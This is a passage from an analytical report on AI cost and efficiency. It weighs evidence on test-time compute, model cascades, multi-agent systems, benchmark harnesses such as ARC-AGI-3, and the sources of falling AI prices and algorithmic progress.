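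Choosing the method by each question's difficulty gave better results than taking the top-rated of many independent answers, with as little as a quarter of the compute (64 samples instead of 256, for example). But this leaves out the compute used to judge difficulty, which was 2,048 samples per question, eight times the larger budget. A practical system would need to judge difficulty with much less compute.

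Snell and colleagues also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, at equal total compute. The developer of the small model saves on training and can spend the savings on answering questions. If the large model has M times as many parameters, the small one can use

**M + 3(M − 1)/R**

times its normal compute per question, where R is the number of tokens the model generates over its life divided by the number it was trained on. The first term is what the large model would use on the same question. The second spreads the saved training compute over all the questions. It contains a 3 because training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as inference.

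| Tokens generated per training token (R) | Compute per question for the small model, as a multiple of one ordinary answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

With light use, the small model did better on the easy and medium questions and on some of the hard ones, but with heavy use it did better only on the easier questions. On the hardest problems, extra computation helped very little at any budget, and a larger model was the better choice.

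This supports the claim about results per dollar, but only for questions the model can sometimes solve and for models that are lightly used. The case is less favourable for large commercial services, which often generate far more tokens than they train on. The large model also answered each question only once, so the comparison does not show how well it would do with more attempts.

The GPT-3 verifier system uses 200 times the normal compute per answer. By the same formula, it uses less total compute than the larger model only until it has produced about 130 billion tokens of answers, or about 650 million answers of 200 tokens each.

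Later experiments report larger differences. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen search method beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. A 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on both MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, with more efficient inference. Both benchmarks again consist of mathematics problems with definite answers, and the best method again depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods on eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters, generating over 30 billion tokens. No method was best everywhere, though for each type of model the best achievable result kept improving as the compute budget grew.

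Reasoning models such as R1 moved much of this work inside the model. They can try an approach, check it and start again within one long answer, so the developer no longer has to program each attempt and revision. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) describes a wider pattern in which developers first build an ability as a system and later train it into a model. For example, prompts that asked models to reason step by step led to o1. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used separate networks to choose moves and judge positions, and its successor AlphaGo Zero combined them into one.

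This pattern supports the claim about faster improvement, because the systems came first and model developers learned from them what to train for. But it weakens the claim about results at any price, because a system may lead only until developers train the next model to match it. In early 2024, for example, AlphaGeometry combined a language model with a symbolic geometry program and performed between the levels of silver and gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Such a result shows what single models couldn't do at the time, but later models may be able to do it alone.

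### Sending easy questions to cheap models

Jared Quincy Davis, who co-wrote the 2024 essay and heads a company called Foundry, has since made a stronger claim. In the TWIML AI podcast interview *Infrastructure Scaling and Compound AI Systems with Jared Quincy Davis* (2025), he argues that a combination of models can be faster, more accurate and cheaper than a single model, all at once. Of the mechanisms in the essay, sending easy questions to cheap models is the most direct way to save money without losing accuracy.

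A router chooses a model before any of them answers. A cascade asks a cheap model first and passes the question to an expensive one if the cheap model's confidence is low, which is known as escalation. If c is the cost of the cheap model, C the cost of the expensive one and s the share of questions that escalate, the average cost is

**c + sC**

A cascade runs the cheap model on every question, even when it discards the answer and escalates the question to the expensive model. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the expensive one, the cascade costs less than sending every question to the expensive model as long as fewer than 90% of questions escalate.

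Zaharia and colleagues cite FrugalGPT, a cascade that some of them helped develop. It could match the best single model at up to 90% lower cost, or do up to 4% better at the same cost. Those are best-case figures and a poor guide to what a typical user would save.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested cascades more systematically, using eight models at May 2026 prices, five benchmarks and nine measures of confidence. For each of 500 budgets, he chose the best single model and the best cascade using half the questions, then compared them on the other half. The table gives costs per million questions. Its last column shows the cascade's average advantage over the best single model within the same budget, as a range across the nine confidence measures.

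| Benchmark | Cheapest model | Most accurate model | Gain from a two-model cascade, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 55.4% for $12 | 84.3% for $80 | 2.3 to 3.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 57.9% for $4 | 83.0% for $40 | 5.3 to 7.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 14.5% for $60 | 81.8% for $1,399 | 2.1 to 3.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 4.4% for $7 | 38.2% for $356 | 6.2 to 8.2 |
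| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.9% for $71 | 70.0% for $387 | 4.7 to 7.3 |

This is direct evidence that the cascade gives better results per dollar, because it and the single model have the same budget. The budgets stop at the cost of the most accurate model, so the comparison doesn't show whether a cascade would also give better results if cost didn't matter.

Some of the gain probably comes from using the whole budget rather than from recognising easy questions. A buyer whose budget falls between the prices of two models must choose the cheaper one and leave money unspent, but a cascade can spend that money by escalating some questions to the more expensive model, even at random. In one of Bouchard's simulations, the confidence scores mostly reflected how hard a question was for every model. Escalating by those scores did no better than escalating at random on three of the five benchmarks,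 yet two-model cascades still beat single models on all five.

Adding a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve the average score in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. Escalation helps only when the cheap model is wrong and the next one is right. Low confidence often means the question is hard for both models, and then the second answer costs money and is also wrong. A third model did help on four benchmarks when Bouchard simulated confidence scores that were much better at separating a model's own right and wrong answers, but the advantage disappeared when those scores also reflected difficulty shared by the models.

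The results come from a single pool of eight models, most of them well behind the frontier by May 2026, and from questions whose answers are either right or wrong. Within this pool, a buyer could also save a lot just by choosing a better model. The small gpt-oss-20B, at $0.20 per million output tokens, was the most accurate of the eight on MMLU and LiveCodeBench, while GPT-4o, at $10, was the most accurate only on SimpleQA.

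### How quickly systems improve

Developers can sometimes greatly improve a system without changing the model. *Towards Resource-Efficient Compound AI Systems* (Chaudhry, Choukse and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines speech recognition, object detection and a language model to describe videos. The system originally handled one scene at a time, leaving most of the hardware idle. Running the steps in parallel cut the time from 283 seconds to between 77 and 83, with the same output.

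The reported energy efficiency gain of about 4.5 times is based on measurements of the graphics chips alone. It comes from a version that runs speech recognition on ordinary processors, so the energy used for that step isn't counted. The version that keeps speech recognition on a graphics chip used 3.6 times less energy than the original. Both savings are relative to an inefficient system, so they don't show how system design compares with a larger model.

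AlphaCode is a less encouraging example of rapid improvement. Six successive changes raised the solve rate of a 1-billion-parameter version from 6.7% to 12.2%, with 1,000 candidate programs per problem. All the improvement came from better fine-tuning. Three of the six changes lowered the score slightly when the researchers added them, including the only change to how the system chose its answers, which was to group similar programs.

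Compute figures also leave out human labor, which can be substantial. One verifier in Davidson and colleagues' survey needed only about 0.001% of the original training compute, but people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds each. The survey leaves the yearly rate of improvement from such methods to future research. The main argument that systems improve faster than models is therefore still that changing a program usually takes less time than training a large model.

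## Do system gains hold at equal cost and with stronger models?

A compound system usually makes more model calls than a single model, and extra calls can raise a score even when the system's design adds nothing. To measure what the design contributes, researchers have to compare the system with a simpler one given the same budget. The advantage may also be short-lived, because a newer model may solve the same tasks without the added system.

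### Simple baselines for less money

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran three programming agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each agent writes a program and runs it on example tests. If the program fails, LDB debugs it, Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before trying again, and LATS searches through alternative versions.

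Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with three simple strategies that use the same tests. "Retry" asks the model again, up to five times. "Warming" also gradually raises the temperature setting with each retry, which makes the model's output more random. "Escalation" starts with a small Llama model and switches to a more expensive one after a failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the three agents. LDB and Reflexion cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its proposed agent with any of these strategies on HumanEval, so they consider it an open question whether debugging and reflection help.

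This counts against elaborate systems more than against systems in general, because retrying until a program passes its tests is a simple compound system, and escalation is a cascade. HumanEval problems are also easy, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and debugging may help on harder ones, such as the software tasks in SWE-bench.

The same paper also contains evidence for those who defend system gains. Kapoor and colleagues tuned a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They optimized for cost as well as accuracy, mainly by choosing which worked examples to put in the prompt. This cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3 70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of tuning after about 1,350 questions.

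### Several agents on one agent's budget

Later equal-budget studies mostly test multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model plan, work and check each other's results. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) argues that these systems should be compared with the best single agent at the same total cost. It counts each message between agents about twice, because one agent writes it and another reads it.

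In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and five multi-agent designs the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and debate, the best multi-agent design, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela say this is too few tokens for useful reasoning. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was either the best or statistically tied with the best.

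They also give a theoretical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents write from C. Then

**I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)**

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so an agent that used its whole context perfectly would do at least as well as agents working from messages. Real models often miss things in long contexts, and Tran and Kiela expect multi-agent systems to become competitive when this happens. The inequality also doesn't apply to a system that runs tests or searches the web, because the results are new information that was not in C.

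In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared a multi-agent system with a single agent in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations, using six models. When they capped the multi-agent system's output tokens based on the single agent's usage, it scored 28 points lower on average than the single agent (95% interval: 12 to 44 points lower). Without the cap, it at best matched the single agent's score, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

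This cap favored the multi-agent system because it did not count the tokens the agents read. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. If reading a token costs a third as much as writing one, reading would account for 95% of the cost before any discount for cached text. Multi-agent systems can add to this cost because several agents often have to read the same instructions. However, the system was poorly built, and a better one might have lost by much less. The agent that planned the work could not see the descriptions of the tools, and when another agent was told to change records, it followed the instruction exactly only about a quarter of the time.

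The design of a multi-agent system can affect its accuracy even when the token budget is fixed. *AgentBalance* (2025) reports that at the smallest of four token budgets, its method for choosing models and connecting agents scored 71.9% on MMLU, while two other multi-agent methods scored 61.8% and 61.5%. At the largest budget, its lead over another competitor was only 88.0% to 86.8%. These comparisons show that some multi-agent designs use a small budget better than others, but not that they beat a single agent.

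### Why more votes can hurt

Voting is a simple way to spend more on a question. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of adding more votes. Four of them, Lingjiao Chen, Jared Quincy Davis, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, also co-wrote the essay that made the case for compound systems.

Suppose each question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one with probability p. A majority of three independent votes is right with probability

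**p³ + 3p²(1 − p)**

The first term is the chance that all three votes are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. Adding votes moves accuracy towards 100% if p is above one half and towards zero if p is below one half.

The table shows a test in which the model is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half.

| Votes per question | Easier half | Harder half | Whole test |
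|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 42.5% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 40.7% | 69.0% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 36.7% | 68.2% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 15.6% | 57.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Accuracy peaks at five votes. At first the easier questions gain more than the harder ones lose, but they soon have nothing left to gain. Even the best setting is expensive. Per hundred questions, five votes take 400 more calls than one and produce four more correct answers, so each extra correct answer costs 100 calls. (The conditions printed in the paper's theorem wrongly predict a steady rise for this example, so the table uses the vote probabilities directly.)

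Chen and colleagues found the same rise and fall with GPT-3.5 on a set of 500 fact-checking questions. On one difficult question, the model gave the correct answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a vote over enough answers would almost always be wrong. They classed 47% of a set of high-school physics questions as difficult in this sense.

They therefore fitted a curve to results from a small sample of questions to predict the most accurate number of calls. The prediction was exactly right on their artificial datasets. But they did not study the cost of the calls, and the most accurate number may not be worth the money.

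A better model can make voting more useful. If p on the harder half of the test rose from 45% to 55%, the accuracy of a single call on the whole test would rise from 65% to 70%, while accuracy with unlimited votes would rise from 50% to 100%.

### Whether stronger models need less help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with multi-agent systems in 260 configurations. Adding agents changed performance by between +80.8% on a financial-analysis benchmark and −70.0% on PlanCraft, a planning benchmark, depending largely on whether the task could be split into parts. Coordination helped less as the single agent's score rose, and stopped helping once that score reached about 45%.

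The threshold comes from a regression, which Yang and Shi explain. With all quantities measured in standard deviations from their averages, the effect of adding agents is

**0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's score)**

This is zero when the single agent scores 0.17 standard deviations above average, or about 45%. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than its precision suggests. The 2025 paper says the effect holds after a correction for having only six benchmarks, while Yang and Shi, who cite the paper as a 2026 work, say the second term does not hold after its correction. In a later check, the rule correctly predicted whether agents would help in 15 of 16 cases, but each case had only 20 tasks.

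Because the gain is the system's score minus the single agent's score, a single agent that does well by luck will appear to gain less from help. Yang and Shi avoided this bias by measuring each model's ability on other tasks, but they could not tell whether the gain shrank as models improved. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, their multi-agent system scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent.

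### One model in two harnesses

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a harness can matter a great deal even for a very strong model. The benchmark is a set of simple turn-based games with no instructions, and a model scores well by working out the rules and winning in few moves.

The benchmark's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI's models had learned to work with their earlier reasoning still available. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

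ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 both on its Standard harness and on a Provider Adapter harness with these two features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
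| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The best run on the Provider Adapter harness scored 37 points more than the best run on the Standard harness and cost 28% less, so higher spending doesn't explain the gain. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better on the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness with maximum effort.

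The model mattered too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, and switching to Astra on the same harness added 55 points. The Next Web notes that the common comparison between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9% changes both the model and the harness.

The harness still mattered with a stronger model, which supports the case for system design. But the Provider Adapter harness mostly lets one model retain its earlier reasoning, without adding a team of agents or a checker, so a critic could describe the gain as the removal of a handicap. ARC Prize says one harness compares models under identical minimal conditions, while the other tests how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

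The gain may not carry over to other benchmarks. These games take many moves, so a model that forgets its earlier reasoning has to work out the rules repeatedly. An exam of separate questions would not require it to remember earlier reasoning. ARC Prize also cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work. Astra already scores close to 100%, so the benchmark can no longer measure how much a better harness would help a better model.

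### Changing the model and the harness separately

*OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, tested each of ten models in five harnesses under two set-ups. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was typically 8.6 points and ranged from 3.5 to 15.4.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that, across many benchmarks, the difference between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the difference between the best and worst harness. But its equation gives each harness the same effect on every model, so it leaves out any advantage from pairing a model with a harness that suits it particularly well. The ratio also depends on which models a study includes, since adding a very weak one widens the gap between the best and worst.

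*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. The next table splits the variation in the 70 published average scores into a part due to the model, a part due to the harness, and a remainder that reflects particular pairings of model and harness, and chance. The second row leaves out Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, the two small models that ran on local machines.

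| Models included | Model | Harness | Pairing and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| The eight larger ones | 31% | 28% | 41% |

Among models of similar strength, the choice of harness therefore explains almost as much as the choice of model. Most of the harness effect in the second row comes from Nanobot, which did badly with nearly every model. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so we can't tell how much of the last column is due to chance. They also used some tasks to choose a harness for each model and tested the choice on others. Compared with using one good harness for all models, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points but hardly changed the average score.

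Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, which supports the view that stronger models depend less on the harness. But the share of tasks completed in full still varied by 9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the test. Costs varied more than scores. The five best harnesses had average scores between 65.3 and 66.3, while their average cost per task ranged from 15 to 24 cents. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost almost three times as much as OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks in full. For a buyer with a strong model, a good harness may reduce costs more than it improves quality.

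The best harness also depends on the model and the task. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four harnesses with four main models under the same resource limits. The harnesses ranked differently across models and benchmarks, and using more tokens did not reliably improve results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) found that Claude models did better with one web-browsing harness and OpenAI's models with another.

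The same leaderboard compared harnesses built for one benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific results and 11 of 12 on fixing software, but the general-purpose one was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Specialised design usually raised both accuracy and cost, and a buyer with a different task would have to pay for a new design.

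### System techniques that models absorb

Schiestle and Imbrie, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argue that models and systems improve each other. They call something a model if its parts are trained together in one process, and a compound system if it joins separate parts with steps that the training did not adjust. For example, a self-driving car can use a compound system that combines predictions from one network for its cameras and another for its laser sensors, or a single model trained on both.

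They describe how models and systems influence each other. New models make new systems possible, as language models did for retrieval. Developers also learn from successful systems what to train into the next model, as happened with o1 and with retrieval. A typical retrieval system uses one component to find documents and another to write the answer, but a later design called OneGen does both in a single pass through one network.

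On this account, a particular piece of scaffolding may become unnecessary, but system design remains useful because developers can build the next system on top of a technique once it is part of the model. Schiestle and Imbrie suggest that a single model may do a job more efficiently, while a system is easier to extend. Scale and system design are therefore partly complements, because experiments with systems give developers ideas for training and larger training runs produce better components.

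Their evidence is a handful of successful cases. They do not count the techniques that developers never managed to train into a model, or measure how long the process usually takes. So their account explains how a system's lead can disappear, but it cannot predict how long a given lead will last.

ARC Prize's results include a newer form of absorption, in which the model writes scaffolding that developers once wrote by hand. A third harness, called PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added another for combat and another to predict the guards' movements, and checked its predictions against what happened. These programs still ran outside the model and depended on a harness that let Astra run them.

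### An experiment that would settle it

The most informative experiment would run every model in every harness, several times, with the same amount of money for each task. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests models and harnesses on medical tasks, gives a way to analyse the results:

**score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation**

The model effect is a model's average score across all harnesses minus the overall average, and the harness effect is a harness's average score across all models minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains of a pair's score after subtracting the overall average and both effects. Repeated runs are essential because without them a lucky run can be mistaken for a good pairing.

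The budget should cover everything the buyer pays for, including tokens read, tool use and failed attempts. The comparison should be run at several budgets, since a design that wins at ten cents a task may lose at a dollar. It should also include retrying, voting and a single long attempt as harnesses, to check whether elaborate designs beat these cheap alternatives. To test the claim that systems are a better investment than larger training runs, the comparison should use small and large models trained in the same way, and count the cost of training them and building the harnesses.

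None of the studies above does all of this. Yao and colleagues recorded costs but did not hold them equal. Zhang and colleagues set the same limits for every pair, but a harness could use much less than its limit. Tran and Kiela fixed the amount of reasoning but not the total cost.

The experiment should also include several generations of models, with the harnesses and tasks fixed before the newest models appear. If the harness effect at equal spending shrank with each generation, harnesses would be a temporary aid. If it stayed the same size, harness design would be a lasting source of savings. If the best harness for each new model still gave an advantage but the old harnesses no longer did, developers would have to keep redesigning their harnesses to benefit from better models.

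## Which driver lowered the price, and do algorithmic gains depend on scale?

Researchers can't rerun the past few years with better chips and unchanged algorithms. To learn which driver lowered the price of a fixed capability, they either work backwards from prices or retrain models with old methods and measure how much more compute those methods need.

### Splitting the fall in price

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues use price trends to estimate what each driver contributed. They assume that sellers of open-weight models can't charge large markups, so the fall in open-weight prices should mostly reflect technical change. They divide the rate of price decline for all models by the open-weight rate to get a rough measure of competition. They then divide the open-weight rate by the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar and call what remains algorithmic progress.

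| Yearly factor, models on the price-performance frontier | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in cost, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Competition (all ÷ open-weight) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Remainder (open-weight ÷ hardware) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The remainder of about 3 does not depend much on the hardware figure. Gundlach and colleagues read a 2024 estimate of 30% a year as a fall in cost, which gives 1/0.7, or 1.43. Their source's title describes a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which would give 1.30 and leave 3.5 for GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.49 leaves 3.1. The statistical error is much larger. Even if the hardware figure is exact, the 90% interval for GPQA Diamond is 1.5 to 6.8.

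The choice of models matters even more. When all open-weight models are included, not just those on the frontier, the open-weight rate for GPQA Diamond drops from 4.6 to 1.2. That is less than the gain from chips alone, so the remainder attributed to algorithms is 0.85, which would mean that algorithms got worse each year. Competition would then be the largest factor, at 3.1. More likely, many open-weight developers were not trying to answer science questions cheaply. Still, the finding that technical progress contributed most to the fall in price holds only for the best-value models.

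The competition factor is also doubtful. A seller charges the same price per token whatever the question, so shrinking markups should cut the cost of both exams by about the same factor. Shrinking markups therefore can't easily explain why the ratio is 1.2 for science and 2.5 for mathematics. Closed developers may have improved faster at mathematics, in which case the ratio attributed to competition includes a technical gain. The frontiers of the two exams also contain different models, and so few of them that chance could explain much of the gap.

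The remainder can include gains from algorithms, data and distillation, and it must include gains from serving engineering. It also includes any gain from newer chips reading from memory faster than their peak arithmetic speed suggests. The price split therefore can't test the claim of *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. It shows that something other than cheaper chips and thinner markups cut the cost of frontier-value models about threefold a year, but not whether algorithms contributed more than data or serving.

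### Separating the model from the chip

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) used measurements instead of prices. They ran small models on chips that a person or an office could own and divided the share of questions each model answered successfully by the average power the chip drew. An answer to a factual or reasoning question counted as successful if it was correct, and a chat reply did if another model judged it at least as good as a much larger model's. The table shows the best pairing of model and chip for each year, with the power calculated from the other two figures.

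| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120B |
| Chip | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Success rate | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Average power | 293 watts | 271 watts | 171 watts |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.0018 | 0.0042 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to models, measured as the rise in success rate from 23.2% to 71.3%, and a factor of 1.7 to chips, measured as the fall in power. Hazy Research's *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025), a summary from the Stanford group behind the study, attributes the model gain to better architectures, training and distillation, so the model factor also combines gains from algorithms and data.

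Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1-fold gain as similar to their own estimate, but theirs is a yearly rate and the 3.1 covers two years. That is about 1.8-fold a year, whereas a threefold yearly gain would have reached ninefold over the same period. Their estimate also measures the fall in the cost of a fixed score, while the 3.1 measures a rise in the score itself.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an 18-fold gain in accuracy per joule, which counts the energy used for a whole answer. They credit a factor of 3.1 to models and 5.9 to chips. On a log scale, models account for 39% of this gain, compared with 68% of the gain in accuracy per watt. Newer chips draw less power and also finish sooner, but only the per-joule measure counts the time saved. Some of the 5.9-fold gain may also come from models, since a model that uses fewer parameters or lower-precision numbers takes less energy per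 answer.

These tests ran one question at a time, so they exclude the benefit of batching. In a separate test on data-centre chips, batches of 64 raised accuracy per joule 11- to 20-fold without changing the model or chip. Commercial operators already used batching in 2024, so they can't have gained that much again since. But serving engineering could still account for a good part of a threefold remainder, though nobody has measured how much it contributed.

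### Retraining with older methods

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They ran ablations on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one part at a time for an alternative, usually an older one. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

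Most changes had small effects. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the step that makes each layer more than a simple weighted sum) gave 1.17. Rescaling the network's internal numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it gave 1.87. A modern optimizer gave 1.67 compared with a much older one. Switching learning rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5%.

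The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four of these changes predicts that a transformer with all four old parts would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues then replaced the whole transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017. Based on the separate gains, the LSTM should have needed 21.7 times as much compute, but it needed 7.9 times as much. The researchers suspect that the parts of a design work best together, so an old part does worse in a modern model than it did among other old parts, and testing parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributed.

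The size of this overlap is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs. Individual runs give 2.7 and 5.9 for the same comparisons, which implies much less overlap among the four small changes.

Even with generous allowances from other research of 2x for mixture-of-experts, 3x for data and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total at this scale is about 76x. The 22,000x figure is 290 times larger.

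### The transformer's growing lead

Gundlach and colleagues' explanation for the shortfall is that some methods give larger gains at larger budgets. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text, then fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute C:

**loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)**

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute removes 19% of the reducible loss from a transformer but only 14% from an LSTM. Setting the two curves equal shows how much compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer:

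**LSTM compute ÷ transformer compute = constant × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1)**

where C is the transformer's compute. The exponent is about 0.39, so the transformer's lead grows by a factor of 2.4 with every tenfold increase. In the experiments, the lead was 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5.

The transformer with four old parts had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, and the choice of optimizer made little difference to the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat these small changes as scale-independent, meaning they give the same gain at any compute budget.

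The other scale-dependent change, the switch from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute to Chinchilla's, matters more at large budgets. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from Hoffmann's formula without running experiments. The next table extends all the gains to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total in logs |
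|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and the small changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The figure of 3.7 relies on the published constants in Hoffmann's formula. Besiroglu's corrected constants give about 2.4 instead, but the combined share of the two changes barely moves.

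A 3,360-fold gain over 11 years is 2.1-fold a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8-fold a year. The remaining 6.5-fold gap between the two totals could come from data, from inventions nobody tested, or from error in either estimate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring to chips in ten years. If they are right, developers with large budgets gained far more from the same published methods than developers with small budgets.

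### What the progress is relative to

If algorithmic gains depend on scale, the measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year and only increases the compute, at the historical rate of 4.1-fold a year. The design's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary dense transformer stays at a factor of 2. The comparison with the LSTM therefore shows rapid exponential progress even though the design has not changed.

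The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is still real, and a developer who kept using LSTMs would fall further behind each year. But no frontier developer uses them, so the growing advantage doesn't make today's transformers any cheaper to train.

### How far the curves reach

The models in these experiments were extremely weak. A loss of 5.3 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP (estimated with C ≈ 6ND), while the result is for transformers trained with 1.3×10²² FLOP. To match such a transformer, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute, or over 10²⁵ FLOP. The comparison therefore depends on how LSTMs would perform with more than a hundred million times the compute used in the largest LSTM run.

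Small errors in slope become large over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it. That finding is therefore more credible than the size of the total, although every version of the calculation assumes that the curves stay straight.

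Poor tuning could also skew the comparison. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite as a precedent the older optimizer in their tests, which long looked far worse than the modern one for transformers, until other researchers found settings that made it nearly as good. The team did search for a good learning rate at each model size, and the one-layer LSTM they used did better than a two-layer version.

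The paper's headline figure also differs between versions. MIT FutureTech, the group that produced the paper, summarised an earlier version that attributed 91% of the gains to the two changes, extrapolated to 2×10²³ FLOP. The current figure of 88% is for a smaller compute budget and an earlier year, so the difference doesn't suggest an error, but neither figure is a fixed property of AI progress.

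### Replies from the algorithms side

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that compute, rather than time, may explain most algorithmic progress. Someone who regards algorithms as an independent driver can reply that the transformer still had to be invented. On the same curves, a developer who bought all the extra chips but kept the LSTM would have wasted most of the money. The extra compute and the transformer each made the other more valuable.

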